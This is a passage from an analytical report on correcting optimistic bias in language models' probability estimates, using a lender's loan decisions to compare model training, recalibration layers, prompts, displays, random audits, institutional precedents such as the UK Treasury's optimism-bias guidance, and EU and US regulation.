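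In the same comparison, a recalibration layer alone achieved most of the improvement that training did. For Qwen3 without reasoning, training lowered the Brier score by 0.140, and Platt scaling alone lowered it by 0.102, or 73% as much. With reasoning, the figure was 91%. Each Platt curve used about 1,000 labels per area, compared with 32,000 for training. Claude Opus 5 with a Platt curve scored slightly better than the trained model with reasoning. Training mainly added better ranking, which a scalar map cannot provide. A lender with 1,000 outcomes and no access to the model's weights could therefore get most of the benefit from a recalibration layer.

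The low probabilities before training may have been partly justified. Igoe and colleagues balanced the benchmark so that half the hypotheses were true, but in one of the source datasets only about 9% of measurements are statistically significant. A model that assigns a low base rate to real effects will give low probabilities, and those may be right in an ordinary laboratory. If only 9% of a laboratory's hypotheses were true, the label-shift formula would change a trained model's 0.50 to 0.09. Training on outcomes teaches the model the base rate of the training set, which may differ from the base rate among the user's own hypotheses.

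### Where training may not reach

Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. These are its Brier scores in the area left out.

| Area left out | No training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on genes | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic links to traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

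Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and the classifier beat that in only one unfamiliar area. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. The researchers acknowledge that even the calibration result may be too favorable, because all three areas had the same 50% base rate.

A lender faces a similar transfer, from public events to loans. Training, like a recalibration layer, needs known outcomes, but the developer collects them instead of the lender. Developers can get many outcomes from public events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes generating large sets of training questions from daily news, and *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on live questions, rewarding it as events resolve. Ye and colleagues got 3,965 training forecasts from 1,028 events by asking about each event on several dates, but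 forecasts about the same event share one outcome, so they add less information than new events would. Loans take longer to resolve, and their outcomes are in lenders' private files, which cover only funded applicants. A model trained on elections and product launches may be well calibrated on such events and still be too optimistic about restaurants.

Training can also leave the model's answers about failure uncorrected if every training question asks about success, because the reward does not directly constrain those answers. If the developer trains on both questions, the total expected reward is highest when the model answers p to the question about success and 1 − p to the question about failure. In principle, training on both would correct both overclaiming and coherent optimism.

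Damani and colleagues' results suggest that such consistency may not extend far beyond the training questions. When only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on questions like those in training but exceeded it on unfamiliar ones, though by less than after ordinary training. Different wording could also be a problem, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the post-trained version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model. For other languages, the developer would need outcomes for questions people wrote in those languages, because machine translations can hide errors.

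A single model may also be unable to suit every user. If two lenders receive similar-looking applications but their applicants succeed at different rates, the model's probabilities can be calibrated across both lenders combined and still be too low for one and too high for the other, as with a scalar map applied to restaurants and dental practices. The developer can't fix this without information that distinguishes the lenders.

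Correcting the bias inside the model can introduce errors for users who already apply their own correction. If the developer corrects the model's rating from 0.72 to 0.62 but the lender keeps its old Platt curve (a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.455), the lender will see 0.51. Developers who retrain for calibration would need to warn their users, who could then refit or remove their recalibration layers.

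### Biased probabilities and cautious advice

A model can give a cautious answer because its cutoff is high, even if its probability is unbiased. If it advises the lender not to fund a project, it may have estimated a 0.62 chance of success and applied a cutoff of 0.70, or estimated 0.75 and applied a cutoff of 0.80. Outcomes alone can show that an estimate of 0.75 is wrong, but not that a cutoff of 0.80 is wrong, because the right cutoff depends on how much a failure costs.

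Negative recommendation scores don't show whether a model prefers the safer option, although Cho and Koshiyama describe such scores in six of their seven models as cautious. An adviser who rates funding a project at 20 out of 100 and waiting at 80 clearly prefers the safer option but gets a score of zero.

In one test by Igoe and colleagues, a calibrated model's probabilities improved decisions only when an explicit rule used them, which is a reason to treat estimates and decisions separately. The task was to choose which of 16 experiments to reveal next. When the researchers asked each model to choose directly, the calibrated model, Ibis0, did no better than the others, and the best choices gained 0.062 bits of information from the first experiment. The researchers then used Ibis0's probabilities, together with a second model that simulated results, to calculate how informative each experiment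 was likely to be. Choosing the experiment with the highest expected value gained 0.155 bits.

A developer who wants a model to be cautious should therefore put the caution in the decision rule. Suppose the developer instead lowers every probability by ten percentage points, so that a project with a 0.62 chance of success gets 0.52. The lender with the 0.70 cutoff declines it either way. Another lender gains 40 per 100 lent when a project succeeds and loses 60 when it fails, so it breaks even at 0.60. It would make an average of 2 per 100 lent on this project, but it declines because of the lowered probability.

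Cautious advice is easier to defend when the user hasn't said how much a failure would hurt them, as when someone asks only whether to put their savings into a restaurant. The model then has to assume a cutoff for how likely success must be before it recommends investing. If it gives an accurate probability and explains the cutoff, a user with more money to spare can apply a lower one. The user can't remove caution that is hidden in the probability without knowing how much it changed the number.

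## What can prompts, recalibration layers and displays do at the interface?

A lender can change its prompts, recalibration layer and display without access to the model's weights. Its software also has details of each query that a developer training a general model lacks, such as the applicant's industry, the language of the application and whether the form asks about success or failure. The lender can use these details to choose a different correction for each case. For example, a coherently optimistic model overstates the probability of success and understates the probability of failure, so the lender can adjust success estimates down and failure estimates up. The lender can also store a separate correction for each model version.

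Choosing the right correction still requires known outcomes or an outside base rate. The interface adds another problem because the person reading the corrected probability may adjust it again.

### Warning the model about its bias

Cho and Koshiyama added a warning to GPT-5.4's prompt that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked the model to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding. They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0.

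The two numbers are not comparable, because Skew is the sum of two answers minus 100, while the mean estimate is an average. The effect on Skew depends on which answers went into that average, which the paper leaves unclear:

- If it includes the success and failure answers as stated, a fall of 3.6 points lowers Skew by 7.2. But a Skew of +10.0 would then require a starting mean of 55, not 49.5.
- If it includes only success answers, Skew falls by 3.6 points only if the failure answers stay the same. If they rise by 3.6 points, Skew does not change.
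- If it combines success answers with converted failure answers (100 minus the stated figure), the fall has no fixed relationship to Skew. This reading fits the starting value best, since GPT-5.4's converted average was 49.4 in a smaller run.

A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its success answers and raise its failure answers by equal amounts. Skew would stay at +10.0, so it is a poor test of this warning. To test the warning, a lender would have to compare the model's answers with and without it against known outcomes. The warning would probably do harm if the lender's model already underestimates success.

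*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions or changes to a plain prompt by comparing the resulting forecasts with outcomes. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The table shows some of the results.

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Change in Brier score |
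|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.3% | – |
| Warning about overconfidence | 45.8% | 0.000 |
| Warning about anchoring | 44.1% | +0.001 |
| Warning about round numbers | 47.9% | +0.011 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Think of 100 similar cases | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 |

None of the three anti-bias warnings had a significant effect. The two base-rate prompts helped slightly, but the gain was significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts significantly worse. The models are old, and none of the warnings mentioned optimism, so the study is only indirect evidence about a warning like Cho and Koshiyama's.

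Prompts can still change the average forecast. In a second study on the same questions, one combination of prompts gave a mean forecast of 38.4% and another prompt gave 50.0%, but neither significantly improved accuracy. A lender that rewrites its prompt therefore needs to refit its recalibration layer, even if the model has not changed.

### Prompts that target a particular error

Asking about both success and failure and averaging the answers removes overclaiming but doesn't remove coherent optimism, as explained earlier. It also doubles the number of queries.

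Translating every application into one language can remove differences in how a model treats the same content in different languages. Mistral Small's Skew is +20.1 in Chinese and +9.6 in English, so translating Chinese applications into English might cut its average overstatement from about ten points to five. The lender could then fit one correction instead of two. But the model's bias in English would remain, as would differences in what Chinese-speaking and English-speaking applicants choose to mention. Translation may also lose details that matter to the decision.

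Stating in the prompt how often similar projects succeed (the base rate) can reduce both coherent optimism and overclaiming. Schoenegger and colleagues tested prompts that asked the model to recall a base rate, which may be wrong, but a lender can supply a published one. The model may still move too far from that rate. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, which didn't state a base rate, one favorable sentence about a scenario raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. To guard against this, the lender can also fit an intercept that makes the average rating match the base rate.

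### Do people use a corrected probability?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the lender's situation. They asked 175 people to act as loan officers, each deciding on 20 applications with help from a small neural network that predicted repayment. Isotonic regression cut the network's ECE from 0.064 to 0.006. Yet people who saw the corrected probabilities trusted the system no more than people who saw the originals, and their decisions followed the predictions no more closely. An experiment with rain forecasts gave much the same result.

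One reason may be that the original network was already fairly well calibrated. Nizri and colleagues suggest another reason based on prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers therefore added a second transformation to cancel this effect. For example, if people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the display shows 90% when the corrected probability is 80%. Decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely.

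That does not guarantee better decisions. Their formula would display a project's 0.62 chance of success as 0.74. A loan officer who applied the 0.70 cutoff to that number would fund the project and expect a profit, which is the mistake the recalibration layer was supposed to prevent.

Calibration made a clearer difference in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In a second experiment, the researchers also told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos.

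| AI's average confidence | Guidance | Recognized the miscalibration | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

Guidance helped most people recognize that the AI was overconfident, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. They followed the AI's advice less often than people with the calibrated AI did (46% against 59%), although both AIs were right equally often. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A lender therefore has a reason to correct the probability itself instead of telling loan officers that the model is too optimistic and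 leaving the adjustment to them.

Other experiments suggest that displayed confidence often has little effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered hard medical questions with a language model's help. Their accuracy was 65.7% when no uncertainty was displayed and between 61.7% and 64.8% when it was, but the differences were not significant. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. It also cites earlier work in which people made better decisions when shown a range instead of a single figure.

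Stating the AI's overall accuracy may not be enough either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to only 49.8%. Experts can be even harder to influence. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that when dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 10% of cases, and better calibration would do little for users who change their minds so rarely.

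A perfectly calibrated probability may still not be useful. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had people guess the color of a card after seeing part of the pile and an AI's probability that the card was red. The researchers kept the AI perfectly calibrated in the three main groups but made its probabilities fit participants' own confidence better in two of them. When people's first guess was wrong, they ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in those two groups than in the third. Adjusting the AI's probabilities using participants' own confidence recovered only about two points. A lender could try this adjustment by recording each loan officer's estimate before showing the model's, but the evidence so far suggests the gain would be small.

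### Words of confidence in different languages

Some interfaces express probability in words, such as "I think" or "definitely". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tests how bilingual speakers respond to such phrases. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

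When the AI's wording was strongly confident, users relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Models hedge more often in Japanese, but the extra hedging may not protect users, because they discount it.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by the share of a model's confidently worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the reliance and error rates come from different questions. They still suggest that a lender shouldn't translate "probably" and assume that loan officers in every language will respond the same way. Percentages might avoid the problem, but this experiment didn't test them.

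### Correcting the same bias twice

People can learn to adjust for a biased model themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers and stated confidence, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. They were told after each judgment whether they were correct. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

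To model what people learned, the researchers applied the Platt scaling equation to the AI's stated confidence. With the overconfident AI, the average intercept fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so users had in effect learned to recalibrate the AI's confidence themselves. Loan officers would learn much more slowly because they wait years for outcomes, and the AI's confidence in this experiment separated right from wrong answers unusually well. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* finds that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

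A learned correction becomes harmful if someone else then corrects the same bias. Suppose a project's true chance of success is 0.60 but the model outputs 0.70. The recalibration layer subtracts 0.10, and a loan officer who remembers that the model overestimates subtracts another 0.10. The officer's estimate is now 0.50, below the cutoff of 0.55, so the officer declines a project worth funding. The same thing happens if the developer fixes the model without telling the lender and the lender keeps its old layer.

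| Who subtracts ten points | Probability shown | Probability the officer uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Officer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Layer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Layer and officer | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Developer and layer | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Developer, layer and officer | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The error could be large, judging by Li and Steyvers's figures. If their overconfident AI switched to the confidence scores used in their standard condition, users who kept their learned correction would take a stated confidence of 60% to mean about a 32% chance of being right. In the standard condition, answers with that stated confidence were right about 96% of the time. The experiment didn't test such a switch. Users with immediate feedback would presumably adapt again, but loan officers might keep the old correction for years.

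Some designers have proposed adjusting the displayed number to offset the user's errors. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) shows that overstating the AI's confidence in some cases can compensate for users' tendency to overvalue their own answers. In an example from *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), an algorithm recommends lower credit scores for applicants of a loan manager's own racial group because the manager is too lenient toward them. If the manager later becomes fairer, or discovers the adjustment and compensates for it, those applicants get scores that are too low. The scores are also wrong for anyone else who uses them.

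A different display may be justified for training staff. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were a type that can indicate cancer. They practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system, while another saw recalibrated ones, which were closer to 0 and 1. Only the first group became better calibrated when working alone, mainly by giving less extreme probabilities. Participants' directional bias was small initially and largely disappeared with either display. A lender could use cautious probabilities in training exercises and accurate ones for real loans, provided it labels them.

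### What a recalibration layer should disclose

A label is necessary because a number on a screen can mean two different things. In the example above, a displayed 0.70 means a 0.60 chance of success if it comes straight from the model, and a 0.70 chance if the layer has already corrected it. An officer who can't tell which it is must treat both cases alike. Any single response is wrong by at least five points in one of them. The word "corrected" would resolve this case, but the lender needs more detail to tell when the correction no longer applies. A record for one application could look like this:

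| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.70 chance of success |
| Correction | Ten points subtracted, giving 0.60 |
| Data used to fit it | 400 funded restaurant loans, applications in English, issued 2020–2021, question about success |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, prompt version 3 |

The officer can see from the size and direction of the correction how much of the known bias the layer has already removed. An officer who would have subtracted ten points doesn't need to if the layer has already done so.

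The lender needs the raw value to refit or undo the correction, because it can't always recover that value from the displayed number. Isotonic regression, for instance, can turn ratings of 0.66 and 0.72 into the same corrected value. Raw values can also reveal an unannounced change to the model. If the average raw rating for a fixed set of old applications drops from 0.70 to 0.60, the lender should suspend its ten-point correction and refit it.

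The description of the data shows where a further adjustment might be reasonable. A correction based on restaurant loans may shift probabilities in the wrong direction for farms or for applications in Tamil. The record should also state that the data include only funded applicants, since the correction may not hold for the kind of applicant the lender used to reject.

The software can use the model version to stop applying a correction that an update has made outdated. The prompt version matters for the same reason, since a new prompt can shift the average forecast. Model developers would have to announce any change that affects probabilities, including changes made under an existing model name.

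A loan officer probably doesn't need the whole record on screen. Displaying the raw value of 0.70 prominently might pull the officer's estimate back toward it, and a general warning about optimism might make the officer discount too much, as in the city-photo experiment. The display could show 0.60 with a note that it already includes a ten-point reduction for the model's known optimism, and link to the rest of the record. None of the experiments above tested such a note. The lender can test it by asking officers for their own estimates after they see the display. If those estimates average ten points below the displayed probabilities, and the officers have no other reason to be more pessimistic, they are probably correcting again for a bias the layer already removed.

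## Should the institution that uses the output correct it?

The lender sees who repays and knows what a default costs, so it can fit a correction to its own applicants and choose a cutoff that suits its finances. Its main difficulty is getting enough outcomes from a representative set of applicants.

### Separating the cutoff from the correction

The lender can make two kinds of mistake. Let C_FP be the cost of funding a project that fails (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of declining one that would have succeeded (a false negative). If a project's true chance of success is p, funding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and declining it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Funding is the cheaper choice when

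(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With our lender's costs of 70 and 30, this gives the cutoff of 0.70 from the first section. The cutoff depends only on costs, so it stays the same whether the model is biased or not.

A biased probability and a wrong cutoff can lead to the same bad loan. The table shows two ways a lender could end up making a loan that loses 8 per 100 lent on average, to a project with a 0.62 chance of success.

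| Fault | Model's probability | Cutoff | What the lender's records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased probability | 0.72 | 0.70 | Projects rated 0.72 succeed 62% of the time |
| Wrong cutoff | 0.62 | 0.60 | Projects rated 0.62 succeed 62% of the time but lose money |

Recalibration fixes the biased probability. It does nothing for the wrong cutoff, because the probability is already right.

If the model is always ten points too high, the lender could leave the probabilities alone and raise its cutoff to 0.80. Its decisions would be correct until its costs changed. If a government guarantee started to cover half the loss on some loans, the lender would lose 35 on a failure, so the correct cutoff for those loans would be 35/65 = 0.54. A lender that corrects its probabilities can just recalculate the cutoff, but one that uses 0.80 also has to remember that ten points of it were an allowance for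 bias.

A higher cutoff also doesn't help when the lender uses the probability for something else, such as setting aside money for losses. If it has made 100 loans of 100 each to projects rated 0.72, it expects 28 failures and reserves 70 for each, or 1,960 in total. If the true chance of success is 0.62, it should expect 38 failures and a loss of 2,660.

### Institutions that already correct forecasts

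The UK government has corrected directional bias in project estimates for more than two decades. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to raise estimated costs and durations and to lower estimated benefits. The direction of the adjustment depends on the quantity, as it does when correcting coherent optimism. Officials should base the size of the adjustment on their own organization's average past forecast errors, or on those of similar bodies. Organizations without such a record can use generic percentages.

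Those percentages come from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which gives a range for each type of project.

| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

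The upper figure is the average past overrun, measured from the outline business case, an early stage of planning. Officials start there and reduce the adjustment as they deal with the causes of overruns. In the guidance's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts at £151 million. Steps such as hiring experienced contractors and using a proven design lower the figure to about £139 million, plus the £0.9 million that the steps cost. Officials need clear, independently verified evidence before they reduce the adjustment.

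The consultancy Mott MacDonald derived the percentages from a 2002 study of large public projects. According to Hansard (2001), the record of the UK Parliament, the plan was to examine 20 years of projects in defence, energy, health, IT, prisons and transport. The table has no percentages for shortfalls in benefits because Mott MacDonald found too little data to recommend any.

The Treasury's approach also shows how a correction can become outdated. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published in June, still adds 66% to the cost of a non-standard civil engineering project, citing the 2013 edition of the guidance. If officials have since learned to make higher estimates, the old percentage repeats a correction they have already made.

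Weather services correct the output of a physical model instead of human estimates. *The Use of Model Output Statistics (MOS) in Objective Weather Forecasting* (Glahn and Lowry, 1972) describes the method. Forecasters collect past model output and the weather that followed at each station, then use regression to predict the weather from the output. If the model is usually two degrees too warm in one valley, the equation for that valley corrects for that bias. The US National Weather Service fits separate equations for different seasons and forecast lengths. For temperature it can fit one equation per station, but for less frequent events such as rain it has pooled stations into regions to get enough cases. A major change to the model can make the old equations wrong, so the service needs an archive of forecasts from the new version to fit new ones.

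In medicine, users of a risk score often adjust it to their own patients. The Framingham score, for example, predicts heart disease using data from residents of a town in Massachusetts. Liu, Hong and colleagues tested it in 2004 on a cohort of about 30,000 Chinese adults. Among the tenth of men with the highest predicted risk, the score predicted a rate of 20%, but the actual rate was 3%. The researchers replaced the American averages for disease and risk factors with Chinese ones, which greatly improved the predictions. A hospital can similarly refit the intercept of a surgical risk score to its own patients' outcomes.

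All three groups had records of both forecasts and outcomes. The weather service has the easiest task, because it observes tomorrow's temperature whatever it forecasts today. The Treasury learns the final cost only of projects that go ahead, and a lender sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

The effect of missing outcomes depends on how the lender chooses which projects to fund. If it uses only a cutoff on the model's rating, funded projects rated 0.75 are typical of all projects rated 0.75. A correction fitted to funded projects is then right for ratings above the cutoff. The lender has no outcomes below the cutoff, so any correction for those ratings assumes that the curve fitted above it continues.

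If loan officers also use their own judgment, the correction can be wrong above the cutoff too. Suppose the lender receives 200 applications rated 0.75 and interviews every applicant. The 100 who impress the officers have an 80% chance of success, and the other 100 have a 60% chance. The lender funds only the first group, sees 80% succeed, and concludes that the model's rating is five points too low. Across all 200 applicants the success rate would be 70%, so the rating is five points too high. If the lender later drops the interviews but keeps its correction, it will rate similar applicants at 0.80, ten points too high.

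More loans chosen in the same way would only make the lender more confident in the wrong correction. The lender needs outcomes from applicants it would normally decline.

### A small random audit

The lender can get those outcomes by funding a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise decline. Suppose it declines 6,000 applications a year with an average rating of 0.65 and wants to know whether that rating is ten points too high or too low. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting an error of size d, the required sample is approximately

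n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.65 and d = 0.10, this gives 7.84 × 0.2275 / 0.01 = 178, so the lender needs to fund about 180 of the 6,000 applications, or 3%. Detecting a five-point error would take about 710.

Near the cutoff, these loans lose fairly little money on average. A loan of 100 to a project with success chance p earns an average of 30p − 70(1 − p) = 100p − 70.

| True success rate of declined applicants | Average result per loan | Result for 180 loans |
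|---|---|---|
| 55% | −15 | −2,700 |
| 65% | −5 | −900 |
| 75% | +5 | +900 |

If the true rate is 75%, the lender has been turning away loans that would have earned 6,000 × 5 = 30,000 a year. The audit could reveal a loss more than ten times its expected cost in the worst row. Applications with much lower ratings cost more to test. A project with a 30% chance of success loses 40 per 100 lent on average, so the lender might sample fewer of these or offer smaller loans.

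A computer should choose the sample at random from the declined applications. If officers can swap out applicants they dislike, the sample has the same problem as the funded loans. When the lender fits a correction for all applicants, it should give each audited loan extra weight, because with 3% sampled, each one stands for about 33 declined applications.

A modest audit can greatly narrow the uncertainty. The German bank's records from the first section were consistent with a default rate among all applicants anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. Suppose the bank had lent to 200 randomly chosen applicants out of the 5,780 it rejected, and 20 had defaulted. The estimated default rate among all applicants would then be 7.6%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 10%.

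The lender should decide which corrections to test before it looks at the audit results. If it tries many corrections on the same 180 loans and keeps the best, that correction will probably look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore require an analyst either to set the list of candidates in advance or to choose between them on separate data.

An audit of five-year loans still takes five years to finish, though missed payments in the first year give an early indication. Lending to people likely to default can also harm them, which is another reason to concentrate the audit near the cutoff. A hospital cannot randomly withhold treatment, but it can randomly select patients whom the model rated low-risk and follow them more closely.

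### Small lenders and shared models

A small lender may not have enough loans to measure its model's average bias, let alone the bias for each combination of industry, language and framing, which takes hundreds of outcomes per combination. With 60 resolved loans, the standard error of the success rate is about 6.5 points, so a ten-point bias is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. If ten such lenders pool their records, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

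Pooling works only if the lenders use the same model version and similar prompts, and if applicants with the same rating succeed about equally often at each lender. A trade association or regulator could collect the records and publish a correction for each industry. Small lenders could then follow the Treasury's order of preference, using their own data if they have enough, otherwise data from similar lenders, and generic values as a last resort.

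Errors are also harder to find when many institutions use the same models. Suppose five lenders each wrongly decline 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, only 0.03% of good applicants are declined by all five. If all five use the same model and cutoff, the figure is 20%. These applicants don't get loans, so no lender learns that they would have repaid. Switching suppliers may not help much, since the three models Spiro tested made highly correlated errors. A random audit by one lender could therefore reveal mistakes that all of them are making.

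### When better probabilities give a worse answer

Even with plenty of outcomes, an institution can improve its probabilities but make its final estimate worse. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) give an example in *Who Gets Counted?*, which studies tools that infer race from names. Researchers use these tools to estimate differences between groups when nobody has recorded race. The main test covered 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race, party registration and age, so the researchers could compare each estimated gap with the true one.

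One standard tool, BISG, estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from how common their surname is in each group and the racial makeup of their neighborhood. A second method, BIRDiE, combines these probabilities with party registration or age to estimate the gap between groups.

In an exploratory check, Pipal and colleagues recalibrated the BISG probabilities. They fitted a regression to the self-reported race of half the voters, applied it to the other half, and swapped the halves. The table converts their reported biases into the gaps a researcher would have published.

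| Measure | Original probabilities | After recalibration | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely race is correct | 74.1% | 77.4% | – |
| Brier score | 0.472 | 0.423 | – |
| Black minus White share registered as Democrats | 54.9 points | 63.2 points | 52.9 points |
| White minus Black average age | 3.8 years | 8.1 years | 4.3 years |

Recalibration improved both measures of individual accuracy but made both estimated gaps much less accurate. The error in the party gap grew from 2 points to about 10, and the error in the age gap from half a year to almost four years. Adding answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the recalibrated probabilities raised accuracy to 81.4%, but the estimated party gap was still 59.1 points.

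The check covers one state and two outcomes, and it doesn't establish why recalibration made the gaps worse. It also recalibrated a traditional tool's probabilities of race rather than a language model's probabilities of an event. But the first section's example of equal numbers of restaurants and dental practices, with success rates of 62% and 82%, shows how something similar could happen to a lender.

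| Model | Rating for restaurants | Rating for dental practices | Brier score | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, ignores industry | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.2016 | 0 points |
| Ten points too high for both | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.2016 | 20 points |

The true gap is 20 points. The calibrated model shows no gap, while the biased model gives the correct gap because its errors cancel in the subtraction. The two models have the same Brier score, so the lender can't use that score to choose between them.

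Missing answers can distort an estimate too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest share of any tool in the test, but it labelled only about half of all the voters. Using its labels, Pipal and colleagues overestimated the age gap by 6.0 years. About 4.4 years of that error came from the voters it left out, because it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. A lender whose model declines to rate some applications should check whether those applicants differ from the rest.

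The institution therefore has to test the quantity it actually uses, as well as the probabilities behind it.

| Use of the probability | What to check against outcomes |
|---|---|
| Funding or declining a project | Success rates just above and just below the cutoff |
| Setting aside money for losses | Predicted and actual failures among funded loans |
| Comparing industries or languages | Predicted and actual gaps between the groups |

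A developer can't run these tests for every customer, because it doesn't know how each one uses the number.

### Who is responsible in law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Systems that assess loans to companies are not in this category, though those that assess loans to sole traders may be. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

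| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and instructions | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Follow the instructions and use relevant, representative input data where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent, trained people to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyze data on performance after release | Monitor the system, report risks to the provider and keep logs |

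A lender that builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model may be both its provider and its deployer. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The lender would then have to measure and declare accuracy itself. The Act sets no numerical standard for accuracy and doesn't require providers to report signed error, so a provider could publish an accuracy figure that doesn't show directional bias.

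The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text.

In the United States, the main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers validation, monitoring and vendor products. But it excludes generative AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They also plan to ask for public comments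 on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

If a bank recalibrates a language model, the fitted recalibration curve might count as a model under the guidance even though the language model itself is excluded. The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates. It doesn't cover simple arithmetic, so subtracting ten points from every rating probably wouldn't count.

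Banks are still responsible for the excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to general expectations for risk management and governance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* adds that regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank that never compared its model's probabilities with repayments could face regulatory action on those grounds.

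Examiners can also use newer material. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including for credit decisions, and has sections on vendors, testing and performance monitoring. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September 2026 for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many well below the $30 billion mark in the federal guidance.
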